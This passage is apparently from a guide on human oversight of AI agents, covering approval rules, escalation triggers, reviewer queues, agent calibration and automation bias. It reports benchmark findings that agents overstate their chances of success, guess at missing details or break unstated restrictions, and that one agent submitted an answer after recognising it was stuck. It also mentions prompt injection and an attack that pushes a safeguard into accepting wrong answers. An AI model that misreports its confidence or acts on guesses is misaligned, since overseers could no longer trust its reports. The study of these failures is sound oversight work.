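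The Government of Canada recommends a confirmation step whenever an agent's action changes a system's state, for example by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating a record. An action doesn't need this step if its impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse it.

A mistaken supplier payment is serious and hard to reverse, so a person should approve each payment first. A mistaken password reset is minor and easy to reverse, so checking a sample is enough. The choice is harder when a mistake is serious or hard to reverse, but not both. A wrong change to a company's ledger is serious, but an accountant can reverse it before the month's accounts close, so a daily check might be enough. A routine email does little harm but can't be unsent, so the company could approve the wording once and then check a sample of the emails.

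When people review the agent's work after it acts, they have to do it while staff can still fix mistakes. If the boiler company can correct a wrong booking until the engineer leaves for the appointment, someone should check a sample of tomorrow's bookings today. An audit every two weeks would find the same errors only after customers had waited at home for an engineer who didn't come.

Staff can also review what goes into an agent. Stability Solutions, a blockchain software company, told IMDA that its employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them. This can stop a prompt injection that someone reviewing only the agent's reply might miss. But someone has to read every message, and the company expects to drop the check as the agent improves.

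Within a long task, the timing of checks also affects how much work the agent has to repeat. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise agents and repair their errors on simulated tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling an online shopping basket. Participants finished 13.5% faster on average when they checked during the task instead of only at the end. The time saved was about 29% when the error came early, but tasks with a late error took 4.5% longer because the extra checks saved little rework.

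The experiment measured time, not harm, and the researchers assumed that each step succeeded 87.5% to 93% of the time. With a more reliable agent, the checks would catch fewer errors and save less time. A payment would still need approval, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work consider mandatory checks on high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### The agent must not decide when approval is required

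Under the six cyber security agencies' rule, designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval. If the agent decided, a single mistake could both cause harm and skip the approval step that might have caught it. For example, an agent that mistook a permanent deletion for routine cleanup would also conclude that the deletion needed no approval.

Ordinary software should therefore enforce the approval rule by holding the action until a person responds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent stop and ask for help when it is uncertain, but any reviews it requests should be in addition to the required ones.

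IMDA suggests that users may set their own limits, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount. But users sometimes misjudge where they need checks. Many of Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checks, although agents often fail at it. An organisation can avoid this problem by letting users add approvals but not remove the required ones.

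### How OCBC, Tencent and X0PA place their reviewers

Three companies describe quite different arrangements. These are their own accounts, and the case studies IMDA publishes do not report how often reviewers corrected the agents.

Staff at OCBC's Bank of Singapore check AI agents' work on source-of-wealth memos after the agents have assessed the client's financial documents, and again when the memo is finished. The earlier check lets an employee correct a misread salary before the error spreads through the draft.

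Bank of Singapore (2025) says the tool cut the time to write a report from ten days to one hour. That figure doesn't include the time spent checking the report, so the bank might need more reviewers if it produced many more reports.

The accounts differ on how independently the agents work. According to IMDA, they act only when a predefined workflow triggers them, but OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* describes an agent that "independently initiates and coordinates tasks". Both could be true if the workflow starts the agent, which then chooses among tasks. In that case, a reviewer should also be able to see which tasks it chose.

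Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets approvals by type of action in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use:

- Reading files needs no approval.
- Editing files needs approval, which lasts for one session.
- Running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) needs approval, which can be permanent for a project or command.
- Making a network request needs approval.
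- Using an outside tool depends on rules that allow it, block it or require the engineer's permission.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. Users and organisations can loosen or tighten the settings for each project.

This saves engineers a lot of clicking, but one approval can cover many later actions that nobody examines. The approval for shell commands also lasts longer than the one for file edits, even though a shell command can do more damage. Tencent partly addresses this by monitoring commands and requiring fresh approval for any that look suspicious, even if an engineer has already approved a similar one, but this works only if the monitor detects the danger.

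X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has recruiters or hiring managers approve the shortlist of applicants and make the final selection. They see the agent's matching scores and the reasons for its ranking, and they can override its recommendations. X0PA also trains them to expect errors in certain cases, such as applicants with unusual careers.

Having recruiters approve the shortlist does not help applicants whom the agent ranks too low for anyone to read. An employer could have recruiters read a random sample of these applications before approving the shortlist.

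### One escalated case, step by step

Suppose a customer of the boiler company, Ms Reyes, asks to move her annual service from 12 March to 9 April. The agent finds a free slot and requests the change. But her warranty requires a service by 31 March, so the booking program sends the request to a person, as it does with any change that would break a warranty.

The program holds the change and keeps the old booking. It also blocks other ways to reach the same result, such as cancelling the appointment and making a new one. The agent can continue with other customers' requests in the meantime.

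The reviewer receives a short request with Ms Reyes's message, the proposed date, the rule that stopped the change, the possible harm (she could lose her warranty) and the deadline for a decision. IMDA recommends brief requests like this, with useful additions such as a confidence score, over long logs or raw data. The reviewer should also be able to open the warranty record instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

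The reviewer has four choices:

- **Approve:** move the service to 9 April.
- **Edit:** offer 28 March instead.
- **Reject:** keep the appointment on 12 March.
- **Take over:** remove the case from the agent and phone Ms Reyes.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents as daily assistants, users had similar options. They could approve each action, give feedback so that the agent would try again, or specify the action themselves. Editing saves time when the agent's proposal is nearly right, but the reviewer can make mistakes too. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on building rules into agent software, therefore requires the system to check an edited action against the rules again. If the reviewer types 28 April by mistake, the booking program will stop that change as well.

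IMDA suggests that reviewers could also be required to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. This would be excessive for most appointments but may be worth the time for a large payment.

The company gives the reviewer two working hours. She phones Ms Reyes within that time and learns that Ms Reyes will be in hospital until April, so no date before 31 March is possible. The reviewer has no power to change the warranty, so she passes the case to the company's warranty specialist. She includes her notes so that Ms Reyes doesn't have to explain everything again. The specialist asks the manufacturer for an extension to 15 April, gets it in writing and approves the original request.

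Ms Reyes needs two messages. The first tells her that a person is considering her request and that the 12 March appointment stands for now. The second gives her the decision and says whom to contact if it is wrong. The agent must not confirm 9 April until someone has approved it, because she might rely on that promise, as Jake Moffatt relied on what Air Canada's chatbot told him.

The log records which rule stopped the change, what the agent proposed, and who decided, when, and why. The Government of Canada recommends logging the detailed inputs to an agent's tools only when oversight, security or the programme requires it. Here, it is enough to record "customer unavailable until April" without mentioning a hospital.

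Finally, the team looks for the cause. The calendar had offered 9 April because it lacked warranty dates. The team adds them, so the program now offers only valid dates. The team also uses Ms Reyes's request as a test case. The six agencies advise organisations to prioritise reviewing high-risk incidents, including actions that human reviewers deny. Someone should check each correction before it goes live, because one reviewer's mistake could otherwise affect every customer.

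### Why a missed deadline should mean no action

If the reviewer in this example had not answered within two hours, the booking program should have left the 12 March appointment in place and passed the case to a supervisor. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. In Besanson's example, a purchasing agent must wait for approval of any order of €50,000 or more, and the system denies the order if no manager decides within ten minutes.

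Treating unanswered requests as approved would remove oversight when staff are busiest. An attacker could also easily exploit this by flooding reviewers with requests and waiting for the harmful one to time out. If unanswered requests are refused by default, a shortage of reviewers causes delays, which staff will notice and complain about.

Refusing the agent's action is different from refusing the person's request. If an agent proposes to approve a benefit claim and no officer responds, the claim should stay open and move to another officer. Automatically rejecting the claim would be a consequential decision made without human review.

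The exception is work where delay itself does harm. If Ms Reyes's message had mentioned that her carbon monoxide alarm was sounding, leaving the case in a queue for two hours could have killed her. Delay can also hurt a patient who is about to run out of medicine, or let a thief empty a bank account while a proposed freeze awaits approval.

For these cases, the organisation has to choose a safe fallback before the pilot starts. The boiler company's software could immediately send approved emergency instructions and call the engineer on duty. A bank could freeze the account for an hour while it finds a reviewer. A pharmacist could have authority to provide a short emergency supply where the law allows. The agent still should not carry out its own proposal. If the organisation cannot find a safe fallback, the work is unsuitable for a first pilot.

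### How long a case waits for one reviewer

Any deadline depends on having enough reviewers. Besanson treats escalated cases as a queue and uses a standard formula for the average wait. For a single reviewer, it simplifies to:

**average wait = ρ ÷ (μ − λ), where ρ = λ ÷ μ**

Here λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, μ is the number the reviewer can finish per hour, and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

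If the agent escalates 15% of 400 daily cases, 60 cases arrive over an eight-hour day, or 7.5 an hour. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case can finish ten an hour. The reviewer is therefore busy 75% of the time, and the average wait is 0.75 ÷ (10 − 7.5) = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes.

| Share escalated | Cases per day | Reviewer busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 50% | 6 minutes |
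| 15% | 60 | 75% | 18 minutes |
| 19% | 76 | 95% | 114 minutes |
| 20% | 80 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 15% to 19% adds only 16 cases a day but makes the wait more than six times as long. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no time to catch up after several cases arrive together or one takes half an hour.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short but a few are long, and that every case stays in the queue until the reviewer reaches it. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait would be half as long. But the wait would be longer if escalations arrived in bursts, as may happen when a supplier changes its invoice format and the agent cannot read any of the new invoices.

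The results are also long-run averages that assume unfinished cases carry over to the next working day. If the reviewer instead started every morning with an empty queue, the average wait at 19% would be roughly half an hour, because a backlog would have only eight hours to build up, but someone else would have to finish the leftover cases each evening.

Besanson compares the average wait with the time available before harm becomes difficult to undo. This is a useful first check but insufficient, because many cases wait longer than average. With 15% of cases escalated, the average wait is 18 minutes, but under the same assumptions about a third of cases would miss a 20-minute deadline. A pilot should set a target for the share of cases that miss the deadline and measure that share every day.

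Adding a second reviewer cuts the wait by far more than half. If two people share the queue at 19%, the average wait falls from 114 minutes to under two. Each is then busy a little less than half the time, so the organisation is paying for spare capacity. Reviewers can use the spare time for work they can put down when a case arrives.

### What to do when the queue overflows

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When reviewers reach it, the organisation can slow the agents, pause those doing low-priority work or add reviewers.

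An organisation can usually give the agent fewer cases during a pilot without much trouble, because it still has its old way of doing the work. If the agent escalates 19% of cases, cutting its intake from 400 cases to 300 reduces the average wait from 114 minutes to about 15. Staff handle the other 100 cases as they did before the pilot, so the organisation has to keep enough staff available.

Reviewers should take urgent cases first, not simply the oldest. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) separates the fixed cost of a human review from the cost of delay, and assumes that the cost of delay rises at least in proportion to the length of the queue. In practice, that cost also depends on what each customer needs. Ten customers who want to change an appointment can wait longer than one whose heating has failed in January.

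Besanson also suggests blocking a type of action if reviewers cannot decide in time. For example, the boiler company could stop the agent from handling any appointment close to a warranty date. Changing the escalation rule so that fewer cases reach a person would also shorten the queue, but the company would need evidence that those cases are safe, and a full queue does not provide it. Managers also should not tell reviewers to spend three minutes on a case that needs six.

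If the queue overflows repeatedly, the agent may not be saving any work. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a queueing model to show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if it reduces the average human attention each task needs. If staff used to handle a case by hand in six minutes and now spend an average of seven reviewing and repairing the agent's version, giving the agent more cases would make the queue longer. A pilot should count repair time as well as review time.

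### Authority, expertise and protected time

Reviewers need authority to stop the agent and roll back its actions, as Reid and colleagues recommend. They also need to be able to reject a proposal without asking a manager who wants the pilot to look successful. A reviewer who can only approve proposals or send comments to the developers has no real control over the decision.

Reviewers need enough expertise to judge the decisions they are given. IMDA gives the example of people who use an agent to write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust. At the boiler company, a booking clerk can choose a suitable date but cannot judge whether a gas fault is dangerous. The company has to know which expert will take that case and who covers for them during holidays. Even trained reviewers may miss errors, which is a separate problem.

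Managers also have to protect reviewers' time. The 60 daily cases take six hours, which leaves two hours free in an eight-hour day. If meetings and other duties fill those two hours, the queue will keep growing, just as it does at 20%. The Government of Canada tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how to handle reviewer fatigue.

IMDA holds that the organisation deploying an agent and the people overseeing it remain accountable for its actions, so the person who gives final approval is not solely responsible for the result. The Government of Canada requires a clearly named owner for each agent, with a delegate for absences. If the owner leaves without a replacement, or nobody is sure who the owner is, the department should pause or deactivate the agent.

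The professional services firm PwC Singapore told IMDA how it divides these duties for an agent that drafts internal reports. The use case owner is accountable for responsible use and for making sure people oversee the agent. A risk team advises on controls, developers build and monitor the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

This division makes it easier to find out why a review failed. If a reviewer had enough time and clear evidence but approved an obviously wrong payment, the reviewer is accountable for that decision. If the owner gave one person six hours to review 80 cases that needed eight, the owner is accountable for the errors that followed. When a vendor supplies the agent, IMDA advises the organisation to set out each side's obligations in the contract. The contract may help the organisation recover its losses, but the organisation is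 still accountable to its customers.

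## When should the agent hand a case to a person?

An agent should hand a case to a person when a fixed rule requires it, when the agent behaves abnormally, or when an error is likely enough to justify a review. A first pilot should rely mainly on fixed rules because, in recent tests, agents greatly overestimated their chance of success on hard tasks and often guessed at missing information instead of asking for it.

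### Three kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The refund exceeds $50; the action is a deletion; the account is marked "vulnerable customer"; the customer asks for a person | Errors within the limits, and situations nobody foresaw |
| Abnormal behaviour | The agent fails three times, or takes 40 steps on a task that usually takes eight | Errors that look like normal work |
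| Estimated uncertainty | The agent gives its answer a 70% chance of being right | Errors the agent makes with high confidence |

Fixed rules suit the checkpoints that IMDA recommends for high-stakes or irreversible actions, because ordinary software can reliably check an amount or a type of action. Whether other rules need a language model depends on how the information arrives. A "speak to a person" button works every time, but if a customer types "this is hopeless, is anyone there?", a language model has to detect the request. Software can also read a note on an account, but it needs a model to detect that the writer of a message is confused or recently bereaved.

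Abnormal behaviour can reveal problems that no rule covers. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes agents that can halt after a failure and return control to the user. According to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, IMDA recommends human approval for outlier behaviour. But a new pilot has little record of normal behaviour, although shadow running can provide some. Monitoring can also miss a correctly formatted booking for the wrong customer.

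Estimated uncertainty can flag a case that breaks no rule and looks ordinary, such as a request for "next Friday" sent on a Thursday. The organisation has to decide how much uncertainty should send a case to a person.

### How likely an error must be to justify a review

Suppose an error costs $200 and a review costs $4. If the agent's proposed action has a chance *p* of being wrong, acting without a review costs *p* × $200 on average. If the reviewer catches every error, a review costs $4 whatever *p* is. The review is therefore cheaper when:

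**p × $200 > $4, or p > 4 ÷ 200 = 2%**

Real reviewers miss some errors. If this one catches only 70%, the other 30% still cost $200 each, so a reviewed case costs $4 + 0.3 × *p* × $200. The review is now cheaper when:

**0.7 × p × $200 > $4, or p > 4 ÷ 140 ≈ 2.9%**

The threshold rises because each review prevents less harm. A case with a 2.5% chance of error is as risky as before, but having this reviewer check it is no longer worth $4.

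The rule comes from early work on pattern recognition. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in a system that recognised printed characters. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model of when a system should decline to answer.

If a review costs $4 and the reviewer catches every error, the threshold for review is a 20% chance of error when the error would cost $20, and a 0.02% chance when it would cost $20,000. Hardly any pilot could show that an agent makes fewer than one error in 5,000 payments, so for costly actions like these, the cost rule amounts in practice to a fixed rule that a person should review every one.

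The $4 should also include the cost of delaying other cases when the queue is long. Because the rule uses averages, the exclusion criteria must still rule out any single loss the organisation cannot afford.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities of error, which are impossible to know in practice. An agent can only estimate them, though its estimate only needs to put the case on the correct side of the threshold. Even so, with a 2% threshold, the agent has to distinguish a 1.5% chance of error from a 3% chance.

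An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results. For example, it should be right in about 90 of every 100 cases in which it states 90% confidence. Suppose a team checks 1,000 of an agent's decisions:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 460 | 92% |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

This agent is overconfident at every level. Under the 2% threshold, it would act alone on the 500 cases in the top row because its stated chance of error is only 1%. The company would expect five errors costing $1,000 in total but would get 40 costing $8,000. Reviewing all 500 cases would cost $2,000. Even if the reviewer caught only 70% of the errors, the review and the missed errors together would cost $4,400.

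The team can recalibrate the agent by treating "99%" as 92%. Every group's estimated error rate is then above the 2% threshold, so a person should review every case. Recalibration corrects the probabilities, but it can't identify which 40 of the 500 cases are wrong.

That requires discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that stated 82% confidence in every case in the table would be perfectly calibrated overall, since it is right 82% of the time, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which cases to review.

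### How well agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 100 difficult coding tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
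|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column measures discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate good work from bad. A coin toss would score 50%. The estimates discriminated poorly and were also too high. Estimates made before the task started discriminated slightly better for all three models, but the differences were not statistically significant.

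Falling confidence during a task was little better as a warning of failure. Claude's confidence fell on 97% of tasks and GPT's on 71%, but it fell by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. An organisation that escalated whenever confidence dropped would have sent reviewers a mixture of good and bad work.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. On one task, where a one-line fix ultimately failed, an agent doing the ordinary check put the fix's chance of success at 85%. An agent asked to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new data, and put the chance at 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, the estimates fell about equally for successes and failures, and simple recalibration would have produced more accurate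 probabilities.

These were hard tasks, and Gemini completed only 22 of them. Developers have also released newer models since. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence is greatest on difficult tests and that models are often underconfident on easy ones. An agent that moves appointments might therefore escalate too many cases instead of too few. A team has to measure how often its agent makes each error on its own tasks.

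*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence scores exceeded their success rate, but concluded that the scores are still useful for ranking cases. A team with time for 50 reviews a day could check the 50 cases with the lowest scores without treating the scores as probabilities. This works only if the ranking is clearly better than chance, and in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment it mostly wasn't.

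Longer tasks need a separate check. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat an estimate based only on the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

### Learning when a person would do better

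Chow's rule is based only on how likely the agent is to be wrong, while a method called learning to defer also uses how likely the person is to be right. Developers train the system on cases for which they have both the correct answer and a human expert's answer, so that it learns which cases to pass to a person.

Suppose an agent is right on 90% of handwritten invoices and a clerk is right on 97%. On foreign-currency invoices, the agent is right on 85% and the clerk on 80%. A confidence threshold would send the clerk the foreign-currency invoices first, even though the agent is better at them. A system that had learned to defer would send the clerk the handwritten ones. The foreign-currency invoices may need a different expert.

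The method needs many cases that experts have already decided. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes collecting these decisions as often impractical and too expensive, and proposes learning from a small sample of each expert's work. Mou and Wynn (2026) write in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most research assumes an expert's reliability stays fixed. Their system uses the expert's recent results to adjust to changes such as fatigue. It outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, but these tasks involve choosing a label, not taking a series of actions.

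Researchers have begun to apply the idea to agents. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), language-model agents learn when to defer to an expert instead of taking another action. When an agent defers, it adopts the expert's answer, which also becomes training material. Because the design treats the expert as authoritative, the agent could learn a tired reviewer's mistake.

A first pilot will rarely have enough data for any of this. It can start collecting some during shadow running.

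### Setting a threshold from past cases

Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold that limits how often the system misses the correct answer. Suppose an agent assigns invoices to accounts and gives each possible account a probability. For each of 99 past invoices, the team records the probability the agent gave to the correct account. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest, and the 90th is 15%.

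For each new invoice, the software lists every account with a probability of at least 15%. If there is exactly one, the agent uses it. If there are several or none, a person decides.

If the new invoice resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with them. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the correct account is on the list. That chance stays the same even if the agent is badly overconfident, but poor estimates produce longer lists, so more invoices go to a person.

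The 90% applies to all invoices, not only to those the agent handles alone. In 1,000 invoices, about 100 lists could leave out the correct account. If the agent handles 600 of those invoices alone and all 100 misses are among them, its error rate on the 600 is about 17%. The team has to measure the error rate on invoices the agent handles alone directly.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. This assumption can easily fail during a pilot. For example, the company might calibrate the threshold on one branch's invoices and then add a second branch, the vendor might update the model, or a supplier might change its invoice format.

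Two papers offer partial remedies. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, which kept results closer to the target on a set of exam-style questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adjusts for changes in the mix of cases. In that paper's language test, the standard method still met the target on average, but its results varied more than the adjusted method's.

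Reading other agents' answers can break the assumption even if the invoices stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes models calibrated alone and then exposed to other agents' wrong answers. A safeguard meant to choose between acting and escalating still accepted the attacker's answer in 12% of the cases the attack had flipped, and in 71% for the largest single model. A team should therefore recalibrate after a change of model or any change to what the agent reads.

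### Whether agents ask for missing information

An agent can also escalate a case by asking a question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 software and database tasks. They removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each task, 1,131 in all. For example, an agent might have to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without knowing what counts as quick.

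The instructions told agents that a knowledgeable person was available to answer questions. A language model played that person and gave the missing detail only if the agent asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all details given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
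|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

On the database tasks, Claude found 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex found 14%. Only about half of each model's questions were relevant. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

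The drop looks especially steep because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in only about 14% of attempts. Most real requests also have fewer gaps. Still, the test shows that an agent not raising a gap is poor evidence that it has everything it needs.

Newer models may get better at asking for help. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.67% on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, compared with 24.33% for Opus 4.6, although the difference is within the margin of error. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks, even in a domain it had not been trained on.

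Missing rules are a particular problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) on 48 tasks. It compared complete instructions with incomplete or ambiguous versions across 20,160 runs.

With complete instructions, agents finished 77% of tasks and obeyed the restrictions in almost 99% of runs. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of tasks but stayed within the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, and no run both finished the task and stayed within the restrictions. The second result matters for a pilot because staff will also forget to write some rules down.

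Agents rarely asked about restrictions because they could finish tasks without knowing them. When the goal was missing, they finished only 13.8% of tasks. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about three when restrictions were missing. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of incomplete tasks with one harness, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A company that changes its agent software should therefore repeat its tests even if it keeps the same model.

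More recent models still ask questions selectively. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of test cases. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

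When users told the agents to let them review an action first, the agents asked in only 78% of cases, so software still needs to enforce any approval rule on payments.

Timing also matters, because an agent that asks late may already have acted on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of 100 sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the session, respectively.

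An agent doesn't have to stop all work while it waits for a person's answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that continues with steps that don't depend on the answer, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. This makes asking less of a burden when one person answers questions from many agents. The agent should still wait before taking any action that the answer could change.

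### Triggers for a first pilot

The boiler company should start with fixed rules that its booking software can enforce. A case goes to a person if the change would break a warranty, the account is marked as vulnerable, or the customer presses a button to speak to someone. A message that contains "gas", "smoke" or "alarm" should trigger the emergency fallback. Keyword rules will miss a customer who writes only that the boiler gives her a headache, so staff should also check a random sample of the messages that triggered no rule.

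The company can also have the agent hand over a case after a few signs of abnormal behaviour that can be identified with little past data, such as two failed attempts at the same booking, an attempt at a blocked action or a task that exceeds its step limit. These triggers are in addition to any requests for help that the agent makes.

The company can still use Chow's rule by measuring error rates for each type of case instead of relying on the agent's confidence. Suppose staff check every booking at first and find that the agent gets 1% of simple date changes wrong, but 6% of changes that involve two properties. If an error costs $200, the expected loss is $2 for each simple change and $12 for each change that involves two properties. If a review costs $4, the company can stop reviewing simple changes once it has checked enough of them to trust the 1% figure, but a person should keep reviewing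 changes that involve two properties.

During the pilot, the software can record the agent's confidence score for each case without acting on it. The team can then compare these scores with the results to see whether using them would have caught the errors that the fixed rules missed.

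## Do human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but in experiments they have missed many, especially when mistakes were rare. The share of errors a reviewer detects is the catch rate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer with a 70% catch rate checks every action. The reviewer stops 140 of the 200 errors, and the other 60 take effect. If each of those costs $200, the organisation loses $12,000.

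### Attention and skill fade

The problem is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial plants in which a computer controlled the process and an operator watched it, ready to take over. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks nobody could automate.

People are bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

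Operators also lose skills they don't use, and taking over from a failing system requires more skill than normal work. Bainbridge reported concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on their experience of running them by hand, which later generations would lack. At the boiler company, a clerk who has booked appointments for ten years may notice that the agent has allowed too little time for a repair, but someone hired only to approve the agent's bookings may never learn to spot such mistakes. The Government of Canada also warns that employees who hand decisions to agents may become slower to notice problems.

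Reviewers who approve separate cases are busier than people who watch dials, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly to them. But if the agent handles 98 of every 100 cases correctly, they too spend most of the day finding nothing wrong.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or miss problems the system did not flag, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. For example, a reviewer might approve a wrong refund, or overlook a second complaint in a customer's email because the agent's summary left it out.

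Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong AI suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms (breast X-rays). According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), very experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestions were wrong, while inexperienced readers' share fell much further, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

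*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI system's advice. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The AI was right in some of those assessments, so the rate when its advice was wrong must have been higher. Making their own judgement first may have protected the experts from being misled.

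The results of such experiments depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker or no evidence of bias. Reviewers who know the work may therefore do better than many experiments suggest, although the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

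The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct AI errors when doing so took extra effort. A review screen that requires one click to approve an agent's action but a long form to reject it could therefore encourage approval.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar rise, from 10% to 31%, when they reduced the share of images with a tool from 50% to 2%.

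Many of Fleck and Mitroff's participants had noticed the tool but pressed the "absent" key too quickly. Another group, who could correct their previous answer, missed only 10% of the rare tools. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained missed tumours, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the participants took less than three seconds per image.

Later evidence from breast screening suggests that experts doing slower work also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that, in a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

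Reviewing an agent's work differs from searching an image for a tool. The tool is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, but a wrong warranty date may look normal until the reviewer opens another record. A reviewer can also look things up. The experiments therefore can't predict a reviewer's catch rate, but some of their explanations could apply to any repetitive check. People may stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything, or their minds may wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider mind wandering the main reason people miss rare targets.

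A team should therefore measure the catch rate again as its agent improves. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 70%. The reviewer now misses 30 errors per 10,000 actions instead of 100, so the better agent is still safer overall. But the reviewer also catches only 70 errors instead of 900 for the same amount of work.

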